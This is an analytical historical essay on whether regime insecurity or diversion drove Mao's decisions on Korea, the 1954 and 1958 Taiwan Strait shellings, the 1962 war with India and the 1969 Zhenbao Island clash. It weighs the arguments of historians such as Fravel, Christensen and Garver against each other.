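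The campaign against counter-revolutionaries is the best evidence for a link with regime insecurity, because it targeted people the party thought wanted to overthrow it. The party leadership issued the main directive on 10 October, two days after Mao's order to enter Korea. During the war the party also carried out land reform and drives against corrupt officials and private businessmen. By 1953, according to Chen, the party had destroyed organized resistance, the landlord class had disappeared, and the state tightly controlled the urban bourgeoisie.

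But these were results of the war, and the party may not have gone to war to get them. Any new government fighting a great power would probably have cracked down on suspected enemies at home. Chen himself thinks Mao would have carried out his social programme without the war, and that the war made it faster and more ambitious. He believes Mao expected such gains, but writes only that Mao "may" have felt in early October that a victory would help consolidate the regime.

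The evidence that Mao fought in order to control his colleagues is even weaker. He was already the paramount leader in 1950, he invited the objections himself, and Chen finds no faction working against him. The war did later make him unchallengeable, and his comrades came to praise the decision as brilliant. The October debates show how much depended on Mao. Nearly everyone around him knew that the regime was fragile, and most would have responded by staying out of the war.

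### The shelling of 1954

After fleeing to Taiwan, the Nationalists kept several small islands within sight of the mainland and used some as bases for raids. The largest was Jinmen, often called Quemoy, off Fujian province. The PLA began shelling it heavily on 3 September 1954.

In Fravel's account, China's leaders thought that a defence treaty between the United States and the Nationalists would make Taiwan's separation from the mainland legal and permanent. The two governments were openly discussing such a treaty. They had signed a military understanding in September 1953, and American fighter aircraft were arriving on the island in growing numbers. Washington had recently concluded pacts with Japan, South Korea, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand, and was planning another for South-East Asia. In July 1954 the Geneva Conference divided Vietnam, as Korea and Germany were already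 divided, and Taiwan looked likely to be next.

In early July the Politburo decided to start a propaganda campaign, "We Must Liberate Taiwan", and to use force to try to prevent the planned treaty. Mao told a meeting on 7 July that China had to find a way to "destroy the possibility" of the treaty being signed. The army drew up plans to shell Jinmen and to take other islands, beginning with the Dachens further north. The shelling was due in early August, but floods in Fujian delayed the guns.

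The closest thing to evidence of a domestic motive is a complaint Mao made in the same period. He said the leadership had failed to put the liberation of Taiwan before the whole people promptly after the Korean armistice, was now about six months late, and would make a serious political mistake if it delayed further. He may have missed the energy that the Korean campaign had given his domestic programme. He may equally have feared that if the Chinese public stopped caring about Taiwan, Washington would conclude that Beijing had given up on it.

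Thomas Christensen has argued most strongly for domestic mobilization as a cause of Mao's crises. But in his reply to Xia, Brazinsky and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 11*, he wrote that mobilization contributed to Mao's decision in 1954 but mattered less than worry about the growing American alliance system. This judgement is somewhat more credible because he credits mobilization so freely elsewhere. None of these accounts describes a threat to party rule in 1954 that Mao was trying to meet.

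Sheng (2008) argues in *Mao and China's relations with the superpowers in the 1950s* that Mao confronted the United States and Taiwan with neither a long-term strategy nor a short-term plan. Mao launched the Taiwan campaign on 23 July 1954 without consulting Zhou, who was still returning from Geneva. Fravel's evidence does show a military plan, with targets and a date, but not how anyone expected shelling an island to deter the United States from defending Taiwan. The United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan in December, and the PLA took the Dachens in early 1955. Hou finds in *Mao Zedong and the Taiwan Strait Crises* that, despite his militant propaganda, Mao never intended to invade Taiwan itself in either crisis and took great care not to provoke the United States.

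### Christensen's argument about 1958

On 23 August 1958 the PLA opened fire on Jinmen again, and also on Mazu, another island group off Fujian. In *Useful Adversaries*, Christensen developed his theory of mobilization for this case.

The policy in Christensen's theory is a long-term strategy for making the country secure. It requires sacrifices from the public now for benefits that are years away, and in peacetime people resist. The leader therefore starts or prolongs a quarrel with a foreign enemy, even where calm would serve the strategy better. He means to keep the quarrel small but cannot be sure of controlling it, and Christensen thinks such small conflicts can grow into large ones, as happened in Korea.

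He applies this argument to Truman as well as to Mao. Between 1947 and 1950 Truman needed public support for containing the Soviet Union, and hostility to the Chinese Communists helped him get it. In 1958 Mao wanted to build up China's strength through the Great Leap Forward, and tension over Jinmen helped him win public support for it.

The Leap needed a great deal of unpaid or badly paid work. Alexander's *The Great Leap and Quemoy Again* describes the dispute that preceded it. Officials on the State Council, China's cabinet, wanted to go slowly and offer peasants personal incentives to produce more, such as higher prices. Mao believed that organizing peasants into very large groups would bring a breakthrough in output without such incentives. Because he rejected the officials' incentives, he had more need to appeal to patriotism to get people to work harder.

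The most radical part of the programme was the people's commune, which merged farms into much larger units and put daily life under collective control. Majalla's *The Second Taiwan Strait Crisis, Mao and the Middle East* cites a later book by Chen for the view that Mao had to rouse the public before he could introduce the communes. The dates support this. According to a memoir by Wu Lengxi, who ran the New China News Agency and the *People's Daily*, the Politburo began meeting at Beidaihe on 17 August to discuss industry, then added the communes to its agenda. The shelling started six days later. The Standing Committee discussed the islands on 25 August and spent the next two days on the communes and on doubling steel output.

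The Cold War International History Project, a research programme in Washington that published Wu's memoir in English, also translated speeches that Mao gave during the crisis. Its translators note that he firmly connected the tension in the Strait with mass mobilization for the Leap. In Wu's account, Mao told his colleagues that international tension was a bad thing with a good side, since it had woken many people up and made them determined to fight imperialism. The press was to go on blaming the Americans for the tension.

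Some details in Wu's account fit poorly with the theory. Mao first told him not to publish any Chinese coverage of the bombardment, and asked for wide publicity only on 4 September, twelve days after it began. The delay was short, but it would be odd if the main purpose of the crisis was to stir up the public. Before the bombardment, the party had also been holding mass rallies across the country in support of Iraq and the Arabs, so Mao did not need the shelling just to give people a foreign enemy to march against.

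### A weakening position on Taiwan

Fravel describes how Beijing's hopes for Taiwan faded in the three years before the 1958 crisis. Zhou had tried a "peaceful unification" initiative in 1955, but by late 1957 China's leaders had concluded that talks with the Nationalists would achieve nothing. China had also been holding ambassador-level talks with the United States in Geneva, but Beijing suspended them in December 1957 after Washington replaced its ambassador with a more junior official.

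Meanwhile the United States was strengthening its military position on Taiwan. In March 1957 China learned that the United States would base nuclear-capable Matador missiles there. American and Nationalist forces held exercises in and around the Strait that November. In January 1958 there were reports that Washington might extend its treaty commitment explicitly to Jinmen and the other coastal islands. Two months later Washington merged seventeen separate military aid agencies on Taiwan into a single command.

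Mao responded with military planning. In January 1958, on his instructions, the air force submitted a plan to move aircraft to new airfields in Fujian. On 27 April two generals in Fujian, Ye Fei and Han Xianchu, submitted a plan for a large artillery blockade of Jinmen. Lei Yingfu, a staff officer who later wrote his memoirs, recalled that Mao believed China's restraint since 1954 had made the Americans and Nationalists think the country was "weak and easily bullied".

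These plans are Fravel's best evidence that mobilization was not the original reason for the crisis, because Mao was preparing to use force months before the summer's drive for steel and communes. But Mao had presented the Great Leap at the start of the year, so the military and economic plans developed at the same time, and a supporter of Christensen could still argue that Mao had both in mind from January. Armies also make many plans that they never carry out. Still, the plans show that the idea of attacking Jinmen predated the Beidaihe meeting.

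### Motive and timing

Fravel explains the motive by decline and the timing by mobilization, which is sensible because neither factor explains the 1958 crisis alone. The American build-up had been under way since before the 1954 crisis, so it cannot explain why Mao acted in August 1958 rather than a year earlier or later. The Great Leap Forward can explain why he wanted tension that summer, but not why the army had been preparing since the winter to bombard this particular island.

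But even the timing has another possible explanation. On 15 July American marines landed in Lebanon, after a revolution in Iraq, and British troops went into Jordan. Wu recalled that the leadership then decided on military action in the Strait, to support the Arabs and to punish Nationalist raids on the Fujian coast. Mao thought that the Americans would struggle to handle two crises at once. The army was ready to shell Jinmen in late July, well before the Politburo took up the communes. Mao (1958) postponed the attack in a letter of 27 July, citing the principle of "fighting no battle we are not sure of winning". When the shelling began, he called the date perfect because three days earlier the UN General Assembly had asked American and British troops to leave the Middle East.

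If the attack had gone ahead in July, few people would now connect it with the Beidaihe meeting. The shelling coincided with the communes partly because Mao postponed it, and he explained the postponement on military grounds. The timing is therefore weaker evidence for mobilization than it appears. The connection may still be real, since the Leap was also well under way in July and Mao may have welcomed the delay because it brought the two campaigns together.

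The end of the crisis gives Fravel more support. On 4 September the Standing Committee decided against an immediate landing on Jinmen. Mao had come to see the islands as a "noose" that he could tighten on the United States whenever he liked. He then began to suspect that Washington would press the Nationalists to abandon the islands, which would leave Taiwan without a physical link to the mainland and make a permanent separation easier. On 6 October Beijing announced that it wanted a peaceful solution, and it later limited the shelling to odd-numbered days. The Great Leap was still at its height, so a leader who mainly needed tension at home had little reason to reduce it then, although shelling every second day arguably kept up some tension with little effort.

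China's later behaviour supports the same conclusion. American support for Taiwan levelled off in the following years, and China did not start another major crisis over the island until 1995. In between, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which needed mass mobilization at least as much as the Great Leap Forward had. Chen, in his review for Xia and colleagues, replies in effect that the war in Vietnam served as a substitute by keeping up the tension that the Cultural Revolution required. That may be right, but if any foreign conflict could serve that purpose, the theory cannot explain why Mao chose to attack Jinmen in 1958.

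Christensen still thinks that domestic factors were arguably the most important in 1958, so he and Fravel weigh the causes differently. Sheng adds two more causes, Mao's wish to lead the communist world and his impatience with Moscow's policy of "peaceful coexistence". Christensen largely accepts this, and regards Mao's ambitions at home and abroad as part of the same drive to dominate. On the evidence so far, Fravel's order of causes seems better, though there is some doubt about whether the Leap or Lebanon did more to fix the date.

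### A confident leader

Neither explanation of 1958 requires Mao to have feared for the party's survival. He wanted the public to work harder than it normally would, but he was not trying to distract it from anger at his rule. The Great Leap Forward had not yet failed in August 1958.

Wu's memoir shows Mao enjoying himself, joking that the leaders have had a pleasant holiday while the Americans have been rushing about, and telling his colleagues that the imperialists are more afraid of China than China is of them. Wu wrote decades later and admired Mao, but his portrait fits what Mao did. Mao provoked a confrontation with a nuclear power over islands he was in no hurry to take, while reorganizing the whole countryside. He was careful in the details, though, and said that the batteries should warn American ships entering Chinese waters before firing on them.

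Some of this confidence was misplaced. *Quemoy 1958: Mao's Miscalculations*, the third part of *New Light on Mao*, draws on speeches that circulated in China during the Cultural Revolution, in which Mao admits that he miscalculated over Jinmen. Nobody can check how accurately the compilers transcribed them. If the speeches are genuine, Mao ran into danger in 1958 because he underestimated the risks, whereas in the theory of diversion a leader accepts high risks because he is desperate. Mao had more reason to be desperate two or three years later, during the famine that followed the Leap, but China started no new crisis over Taiwan in those years.

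## The war with India in 1962

When China went to war with India in October 1962, the party was in far more trouble than it had been when Mao shelled Jinmen four years earlier. The famine was only just ending, tens of thousands of people had fled Xinjiang that spring, and the PLA had recently finished suppressing the revolt in Tibet.

In *China's Decision for War with India in 1962*, Garver reconstructs the decision from India's official history of the war and from Chinese memoirs and military histories, most of them from the 1990s. He warns that the Chinese books give few exact dates and that the party still expected scholars to justify its wars. The fullest account of Mao's thinking comes from a popular book that the authorities soon banned, perhaps because it quoted him too freely.

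### The forward policy

When the dispute began in 1953, neither side had troops on most of the disputed land. After Nehru rejected Zhou Enlai's proposed exchange in 1960, China kept moving into unoccupied land. By late 1961, India's Intelligence Bureau counted as many as 21 new Chinese posts in the western sector, controlling another 4,600 square kilometres. About 9,000 square kilometres there were still unoccupied.

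In November 1961 Nehru ordered the Indian army to set up its own posts in the disputed areas, which became known as the forward policy. By Fravel's count, India built 36 posts in the west during the spring and summer of 1962, some of them behind Chinese positions, and occupied about 3,000 square kilometres. (India's foreign office claimed more than 5,000 by the end of June.) It built another 34 in the east, several of them north of the McMahon Line, which India itself claimed as the boundary.

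Indian leaders assumed that China would not use force against the posts. At first Chinese troops withdrew when they came across a new one, which encouraged India to build more. Mao compared India to a chess player pushing pawns across the middle of the board, and said China could set out a few pawns too and take any of India's that crossed. The CMC resumed the patrols near the McMahon Line that Mao had suspended in 1959 to prevent clashes, and Mao insisted on personally approving any first shot.

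On 26 February 1962 Beijing proposed negotiations, but India replied that China must first withdraw from Aksai Chin in the west. Mao then adopted a policy he called "armed coexistence". Chinese troops would stop retreating and build posts around any Indian post that threatened to cut them off, but would try to avoid bloodshed. In July he made this a formal directive to hold blocking positions. Orders to the Xinjiang command told soldiers to warn approaching Indians several times, and to prepare to defend themselves only if the Indians came within fifty metres.

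These precautions did not prevent shooting. The two sides had already exchanged fire in May, and in July Indian headquarters allowed post commanders to fire if the Chinese threatened them. On 21 July troops fought for twenty minutes near a new Chinese post, and the PLA then let the Indians withdraw.

### The Taiwan scare of June 1962

Meanwhile, Chinese leaders were more worried about the coast. By late May they had concluded that Chiang Kai-shek was seriously preparing to invade. In early June the CMC told five coastal provinces to prepare for an attack and sent five divisions there.

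Zhou also recalled Wang Bingnan, his envoy to the Warsaw talks, from holiday and sent him back to find out whether Washington would support Chiang. On 23 June the American ambassador, John Cabot, told Wang that his government did not intend to support an attack on the mainland. Washington also dissuaded Chiang from attacking. China had been weak, had believed that an enemy was exploiting its weakness, and had prepared to fight, but it did not need to once the threat had gone.

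In a speech that June, Zhou said the Americans and Chiang were using China's "dire straits to carry out provocations", and that Soviet leaders were also exploiting its difficulties. Wang Enmao, the party's chief in Xinjiang, said the unrest there was "absolutely not accidental". Fravel argues that China's leaders saw the Indian posts as one more attempt by outsiders to exploit trouble at home. But Zhou did not mention India in the passage Fravel quotes, and the evidence that leaders saw India this way comes from later in the year.

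Cabot's assurance also mattered for the Indian border. According to Frontline's *The CIA papers*, it freed half a million Chinese troops in Fujian. Wang Bingnan later learned that it had played a "very big role" in Beijing's decisions. In July an international agreement to neutralize Laos made an American-backed attack from the south less likely. In mid-October Khrushchev told China's ambassador that Moscow would stand with China in a war with India. He probably wanted Chinese support in the coming crisis over Cuba.

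China therefore attacked after its worst fears had eased. If weakness alone had led its leaders to attack, they would more likely have done so in May or June. They seem to have felt vulnerable enough to want to teach India a lesson, but waited until they could do so without fighting on two fronts.

### From Dhola to the ceasefire

In July Zhou asked Foreign Minister Chen Yi, who was in Geneva for the Laos conference, to approach India's defence minister, Krishna Menon. Chen proposed that the two countries jointly announce future talks on preventing border clashes. Menon answered that there was no border problem, since Indian maps clearly showed the boundary. When Chen reported this, Zhou concluded that Nehru seemed to want a war. In August India again told Beijing that China had to leave the land India claimed before negotiations could begin.

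The dispute reached a crisis at Dhola, a post India had set up in June below the Thag La ridge, near Bhutan. The post stood north of the McMahon Line as originally drawn, but India regarded the ridge as the effective boundary. On 8 September Chinese soldiers came down the ridge and surrounded the post. Garver puts their number at 800, while Fravel describes a single company and says Indian reports deliberately exaggerated its size. The news caused an outcry in India, and the government ordered the army to clear the ridge. India's chief of general staff believed from experience in the west that "a few rounds fired at the Chinese would cause them to run away".

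Clashes followed on 20 and 24 September, and India created a new army corps for operations against China. On 3 October Beijing again offered talks. India rejected the offer on the 6th, its third refusal to negotiate without preconditions. Probably on the same day, Mao, Zhou and Defence Minister Lin Biao agreed to fight. Zhou said, "We wanted India to be like Nepal, Burma, or Mongolia", but added that Nehru had closed every road. The leadership authorized a "fierce and painful" blow, and on 8 October the General Staff issued an advance order for the campaign.

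Indian troops then tried to outflank the ridge. On 10 October a Chinese battalion drove them back in a fight that killed eleven Chinese soldiers. This clash gave China a useful justification, but Mao had already decided in principle to attack. The CMC formally approved the operation on 16 October, and an enlarged Politburo meeting did so on the 18th. The offensive began on 20 October.

Chinese troops took Tawang, the main town in that part of the eastern sector, within four days, and fought in the west until 27 October. Zhou offered talks again and the front was largely quiet for three weeks. India resumed its attacks on 14 November. Four days later China launched a second, much larger offensive, which broke the Indian defences in the east and reached the southern edge of the Himalayas. On 22 November China declared a unilateral ceasefire. Its forces then withdrew to 20 kilometres behind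 what Beijing considered the line of control of November 1959 (Jash, 2018, *Mao Zedong's Art of 1962 War*).

Before the fighting began, China had already planned to withdraw quickly. The Central Military Commission's staff proposed this because of "practical difficulties associated with China's domestic situation". This is one of the few recorded links between conditions at home and the military plan, and its effect was to shorten the war.

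### How much "weak and easily bullied" proves

Lei Yingfu, a staff general, had reported in August that only fighting would stop the Indian advance. On 16 October he gave Mao five reasons for India's behaviour. He repeatedly said that Nehru thought China, surrounded by hostile powers and short of money, would threaten but not fight. Mao replied that in that case China had no choice but to fight. In *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War*, Fravel quotes a senior general, almost certainly Lei, as saying that India saw China as "weak and easily bullied". Fravel takes this as evidence that China used force to show resolve from a position of weakness.

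The phrase is less conclusive than it looks. It comes from a memoir Lei published in 1997, and he used similar words to explain the shelling of Jinmen in 1958, when the party felt confident. Mao evidently disliked looking weak whether or not there was trouble at home. Lei was also explaining India's motives ten days after Mao had decided on war.

Somewhat better evidence comes from late September, when Mao and his colleagues reconsidered armed coexistence. According to the military historian Xu Yan, they thought Nehru was counting on China's economic difficulties, its quarrel with Moscow, its preoccupation with the Pacific coast and its shortage of troops in Tibet. Only the economic difficulties were a domestic problem, and they had weakened the country as well as the party. China's leaders connected the Indian advance with these troubles, but the record does not show they feared that failing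 to respond would bring down the party.

China's leaders may also have misread why India was confident. Garver attributes Indian confidence mainly to a belief that war between major powers had become obsolete, because it could turn nuclear and because world opinion would condemn the attacker. Nehru would probably have made the same mistake even if China had been well fed. Lei's list also included the claim that Nehru wanted to divert attention from class conflict in India, so the clearest references to diversion in the Chinese record are about India.

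### Deterrence and a slipping claim

Allen Whiting, whose earlier book explained China's entry into the Korean War, set out the classic account of the 1962 war in *The Chinese Calculus of Deterrence* (1975). He argued that Beijing was trying to stop the Indian advance and attacked only after India had ignored increasingly severe warnings backed by increasingly strong military moves. Whiting had to infer this from public statements, but later Chinese sources largely support him. They report that Mao expected a victory to keep the border quiet, for ten years in one version and thirty in another.

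Whiting also thought the three-week lull was meant to give India a chance to back down. Garver finds this plausible but has no Chinese document that confirms it. He also finds no record of a new decision for war in November, so China's leaders had probably approved a staged campaign from the start.

Fravel accepts Whiting's account and adds that China was losing territory in a dispute where much of the land was still open to whoever arrived first. Chinese planners also had a reason not to wait, because heavy snow would soon close the passes and India might have better-equipped troops in place by the next summer. The theory of a declining claim should still be applied carefully here, because China held Aksai Chin and was much stronger along the front.

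China's choice of where to attack helps to distinguish between its possible motives. India had gained most in the west, so a government intent on recovering land would have attacked mainly there. Mao chose the east partly because India could bring up larger forces there, which would make their defeat more painful. China then gave up nearly all the land it had captured there. This looks like an attempt to change Indian behaviour, a motive that Fravel's theory allows for.

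Later clashes on the same border offer a rough test of whether turmoil at home made China more forceful. In September 1967, at the height of the Cultural Revolution, Chinese troops attacked Indians who were building a fence at the Nathu La pass. The fighting killed 32 Chinese and 65 Indian soldiers. In 1986, when China was calm at home, it occupied an Indian observation post near Thag La. Both sides sent in several divisions, but the crisis ended without a war.

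Fravel gives China's greater stability as one reason the outcome differed in 1986–87. He also notes that India's advance was confined to a small area and that China could match its deployments. Either fact alone might explain China's restraint. The 1986 case shows that China would use some force over this border even without trouble at home. Insecurity may have affected how much force it used.

### What Beijing thought India wanted in Tibet

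Chinese histories trace the war to an Indian plan to take Tibet or turn it into a buffer state. Mao held this view by April 1959, when he ordered the press to attack "Indian expansionists". That October, Khrushchev told him that the revolt in Tibet was the Chinese party's fault, but Mao insisted on blaming Nehru. Tibet was still first on Lei's list of Indian motives in 1962.

Garver considers the belief badly wrong. India had formally recognized Tibet as Chinese in 1954. It discouraged Tibetan appeals to the United Nations before and after the revolt, and Nehru told the Dalai Lama that independence was impractical. Garver thinks Nehru wanted Tibet to have some autonomy under Chinese sovereignty, partly because that would mean fewer Chinese troops near India.

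The evidence about the rebels' weapons is less clear. The CIA sent the rebels about 250 tons of arms and supplies between 1957 and 1961, and Garver guesses that Nehru knew roughly what was happening and deliberately ignored it. That would have given Beijing some grounds for suspicion, but hardly for concluding that India wanted to rule Tibet.

Garver explains the mistake with two ideas from psychology. Mao attributed Nehru's behaviour to his character and class, and overlooked the pressure on him from an Indian public angry about the repression in Tibet. Mao also blamed India for the Tibetan revolt because he could not accept that Chinese policies he thought progressive had provoked it. He probably believed that Nehru was to blame, because he said so in private conversation as well as in propaganda.

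If Garver is right, fear for the party's rule in Tibet influenced the war by making a border dispute look like part of a plot against that rule. This is the strongest case for regime insecurity as a cause of the war, and it doesn't require Mao to have wanted a distraction. But Mao's belief in a plot cannot explain the war by itself, because he already held it when he pulled troops back from the border in 1959 and when Zhou offered India a compromise in 1960. He turned to force after the Indian army moved forward. His beliefs about Tibet may have made him less willing to see that move as Nehru's attempt to satisfy domestic critics.

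The war also created a new danger in Tibet, because India afterwards raised a well-trained force of about 6,000 Tibetans. Resentment of the defeat helped push India towards the Soviet Union.

### Who provoked whom

In a study of India's decisions from 1959 to 1963, Hoffmann tries to reconcile two long-standing versions of events. The earliest accounts presented India as the victim of Chinese betrayal and expansion. From the 1970s, others argued that India's refusal to compromise had provoked China into war. Maxwell made the best-known case for Indian responsibility in *India's China War* (1970), and Garver finds that Chinese sources support Maxwell's view that Beijing was reacting to what it saw as Indian encroachment.

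According to Pardesi, Nehru said after the war that China had wanted to expand and to humiliate India. China's withdrawal makes territorial expansion an unlikely aim. Humiliation is more plausible, since Mao asked for a blow that would hurt.

The 21 posts that China set up before India's forward policy give India's defenders a better argument. Each government thought it was stopping the other from taking empty land. Mastro, who used Chinese foreign ministry archives and interviewed former Indian leaders, contrasts India's strict preconditions for talks with China's willingness to talk without any. But China's repeated offers were less generous than they sound, because China already held Aksai Chin, the land it most wanted, and could keep it for as long as the talks lasted.

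Balazs points out that the second part of the Henderson Brooks report, the Indian army's inquiry into the defeat, is still classified and that Chinese primary documents are hard to find. On motive, however, both versions are consistent with Chinese leaders having sincerely believed that India was advancing on them.

### Mao's return to command

Another explanation concerns Mao's position in the party. After the Great Leap failed, he withdrew from day-to-day policymaking, and Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping took over the recovery. He reasserted himself at a conference at Beidaihe in August 1962. At the Tenth Plenum, a full meeting of the Central Committee in late September, he revived the language of class struggle and attacked the retreat from collective farming. He decided to go to war with India less than two weeks later.

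Georgia Tech's *Garver on a Second Sino-Indian War* (2012) attributes the war "in great measure" to Mao's need to regain control of the party. Indian Defence Review's *Why Mao attacked India in 1962* (2011) also points to political pressures on Mao, but acknowledges that sources are sparse. Garver's own study is more cautious. He notes that the war coincided with Mao's campaign over agriculture but does not test whether the two were linked, and he thinks the border and Tibet are enough to explain the decision.

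The coincidence in time is real, but little else supports elite consolidation as the motive. Mao took personal charge of the border dispute soon after the forward policy began, months before his return at Beidaihe, and he spent most of that time holding the army back. He did not have to force the war on reluctant colleagues, as he had in 1950. Zhou argued for it, and Liu and Deng attended the meeting that approved it. None of these accounts describes Mao using the war to remove a rival. (Authors writing under party supervision might have left out any dissent.)

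China also kept making concessions after the plenum. Its border settlements with Mongolia and Pakistan went ahead that winter, so a more radical line at home did not automatically mean a harder line on the borders. Victory over India may well have raised Mao's standing, but he would probably have faced the same choice at Thag La even if he had never stepped back from day-to-day leadership.

The idea that Mao went to war to divert attention from problems at home fits the case even less well. China kept offering talks until early October, and India could have prevented the war by accepting. Mao's planners also saw conditions in China as a reason to finish the war quickly.

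### Why India and not Mongolia

One proposed explanation for the party's behaviour in 1962 is that it compromised with neighbours who could help it rule and attacked those it thought were exploiting its weakness. Comparing how it treated different neighbours that year provides a rough test of this explanation.

| Opponent or neighbour | Did it seem to exploit China's troubles? | What it did | China's response |
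|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | No clear sign | Agreed to talks | Concessions |
| Pakistan | No clear sign | Had asked for talks | Concessions |
| North Korea | Yes, by one account | Asked for a settlement | Concessions |
| Soviet Union | Yes, in Xinjiang | Encouraged flight, in Beijing's view | Protests, then talks |
| Nationalists on Taiwan | Yes | Prepared to invade | Mobilization, no war |
| India | Yes | Built posts and refused talks without preconditions | War |

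Being able to help the party did not protect a neighbour from attack. India could have helped more than almost anyone, because it bordered Tibet and sheltered the Dalai Lama and thousands of refugees. Beijing had originally wanted a settlement with India for that reason.

China did not always attack countries that exploited its weakness. If Shen and Xia are right, North Korea deliberately took advantage of China's difficulties and gained a favourable treaty. China blamed the Soviet Union for the exodus from Xinjiang, yet according to Fravel it had decided by the spring of 1962 to seek border talks with Moscow. Soviet military strength was an obvious reason for caution, so the Soviet case cannot show whether China would have been as patient with a weaker country.

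India differed from the others in its military actions and its negotiating position. North Korea asked for land and offered a settlement in return. India put soldiers on land that China claimed, continued after repeated warnings, and would not discuss a compromise until China had left Aksai Chin. China could also expect to defeat India quickly. A better rule is that Beijing conceded land where doing so could settle the dispute, and used force where it thought a neighbour was taking land and would not bargain, provided that it could win without unacceptable losses.

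Most of this rule would apply to a secure government too. Zhou's remark about Nepal, Burma and Mongolia suggests that he had wanted a similar settlement with India, and Garver thinks Nehru could probably have won Indian public support for the 1960 exchange and avoided the war. Insecurity helps explain why Beijing was so ready to compromise, and perhaps why it hit back so hard when India refused. It is much less clear that a stronger party would have left the Indian posts alone.

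The concessions and the war were also connected. Fravel links the timing of China's settlements with its other neighbours partly to its failure to get India to negotiate. With the Nationalists restrained and the smaller neighbours willing to settle, China could concentrate on India.

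## The clash with the Soviet Union in 1969

In 1962 China blamed the Soviet Union for the flight from Xinjiang but did not use force against it. On 2 March 1969, Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that Russians call Damansky. The Soviet Union had far better weapons, and China had just been through nearly three years of disorder that Mao had started. Fravel thinks diversion explains almost none of China's conflicts, but he calls this one perhaps the only possible exception.

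### The ambush

Zhenbao lay on the Chinese side of the main channel. Moscow claimed it under an 1860 treaty, although Soviet negotiators had been willing to give it up in 1964. For years border guards had fought over such islands with sticks and water hoses. On 5 January 1968, four Chinese died in a skirmish on Qiliqin, an island north of Zhenbao.

Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, uses Chinese and Russian sources to trace what followed. The Central Military Commission told two military regions to prepare a counter-attack and to choose a "politically advantageous time, place, and situation". Selected troops went to Qiliqin, but Soviet patrols became less frequent and the troops had no chance to counter-attack. The next winter the two sides clashed nine times on or near Zhenbao, and on 9 February 1969 Soviet guards fired warning shots for the first time. Ten days later the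 General Staff and the foreign ministry approved an attack at Zhenbao. Mao agreed and told Zhou Enlai to oversee it. The troops were to fight quickly, withdraw, and bring back proof such as photographs or captured weapons.

About 300 Chinese soldiers dug in on the island overnight. Around eleven in the morning, another 20 or 30 marched across the ice in plain sight, shouting Maoist slogans. When Soviet guards came to order them off, as they usually did, the front row scattered and the row behind opened fire. The hidden troops then joined in. The Soviets lost 31 men, according to Radchenko's *The Island That Changed History*.

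Beijing said the Soviets had attacked first, and some Western writers believed it. Goldstein interviewed eleven Russian and seven Chinese specialists in 2000 for *Return to Zhenbao Island* and found broad agreement that China had planned the attack. The Chinese scholars took some risk in contradicting their government, which makes their testimony more credible.

On 15 March the two sides fought over the island again, this time for nine hours. China sent in about 2,000 men. The Soviets used at least 50 tanks and armoured vehicles, fired some 10,000 artillery rounds and launched Grad rockets, which they had never used in battle before. Gerson thinks Moscow probably started this battle in retaliation, but Ryabushkin, in *Origins and Consequences of the Soviet-Chinese Border Conflict of 1969*, blames China for this battle too. Nobody has reliable figures for the losses. The historian Thomas Robinson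 put them at 60 Soviets and 800 Chinese in one work, and at 140 Soviets and 39 Chinese in a later one.

### The Cultural Revolution and the Ninth Congress

Young Red Guards led the Cultural Revolution's attack on the party establishment, and rival factions were soon fighting each other. In 1967 Mao ordered the army to quell unrest in many provinces. In July 1968 he let security forces and workers suppress the radical students at Beijing's universities. He told the students that the workers, the peasants and the people of the capital were unhappy, and asked, "Can you unite the whole country this way?" By then the army was the only national institution still more or less intact. Mao planned to rebuild the party's leadership at its Ninth Congress in April 1969, the first since 1956.

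Whether this amounts to regime insecurity is debatable. Nobody was close to overthrowing Mao, but the disorder had wrecked much of the party's machinery for governing, and he had reason to fear losing control of it.

Li Danhui, a Chinese historian of the Cold War, told Goldstein that Mao wanted to use the clash to unite the party at the congress, and also the country. She called it "foreign-domestic policy". Yang Kuisong, another Chinese historian, has written that the clashes resulted mainly from Mao's "domestic mobilization strategies" and his worries about the Cultural Revolution. Goldstein finds this more convincing than any explanation based on a Soviet threat, and suggests that the case may support the theory of diversionary war.

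Mao made use of the clash. Yang found a record of Mao saying after the fighting that China should let the Soviets in because it "will help us in our mobilization". According to Ryabushkin, Sun Yuguo, who had commanded the decoy party on the ice, gave a speech at the congress and then rushed to shake the leaders' hands while the delegates cheered. Defence Minister Lin Biao told the delegates to prepare for a large, possibly nuclear, war.

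But all of this happened after the ambush, so it is weak evidence of why Mao ordered it. Mao may also have meant mobilization for war rather than for his programme at home. In her written work, Li also gives Mao a foreign motive, presenting the attack as the crucial step in his plan to restore relations with the United States. Yang doubts this, and another Chinese historian, Niu Jun, argues that the opening to Washington resulted from the clash and did not motivate it.

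Other explanations involve rivalry within the elite. Ryabushkin suggests that Mao wanted to silence delegates who sympathized with Liu Shaoqi, the purged leader who had favoured better relations with Moscow, but he admits that he is guessing. Roderick MacFarquhar, a historian of the Cultural Revolution, raised the possibility that Lin had ordered the ambush on his own to raise the army's standing. Mao's approval of the plan makes that very unlikely. Goldstein adds that the army did not need to take such a risk, because it was gaining power anyway.

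### The Soviet build-up

Fravel attributes the ambush to China's weakening position on the border. The Soviet Union had doubled its divisions in the Russian Far East and Mongolia, and from early 1967 its troops patrolled disputed areas more aggressively. Gerson cites CIA estimates that the Soviet Union had 14 divisions near the border in 1965, only two of them ready for combat, and between 27 and 34 in 1969, about half of them ready. Moscow also deployed nuclear missiles there from 1967.

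In August 1968 Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia to stop a communist government's liberal reforms. Moscow then claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries, a claim that became known as the Brezhnev Doctrine. Gerson thinks the invasion, the build-up and the border violence together persuaded Mao that he had to show the Soviets that China would fight.

Goldstein doubts that the Soviet threat was so serious. By the figures he uses, China had 47 divisions in its border provinces against 22 Soviet ones. Moscow had been intervening in Eastern Europe since the 1950s, at times with Mao's support. In the three years after the ambush, the Soviets added 18 to 20 divisions in the Far East while China added two near the border, which suggests Moscow had been less prepared. Yang told Goldstein that Mao thought China had the advantage.

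Goldstein's figures make a Soviet invasion in 1969 look unlikely. But they are weaker evidence against Fravel's argument, which depends on the balance getting worse for China and not on who had more troops at the time. The count of divisions also overstates China's strength, since its troops were lightly armed and mostly on foot. If Mao believed he had a local advantage, that helps explain why he thought a small attack was safe, whatever his motive.

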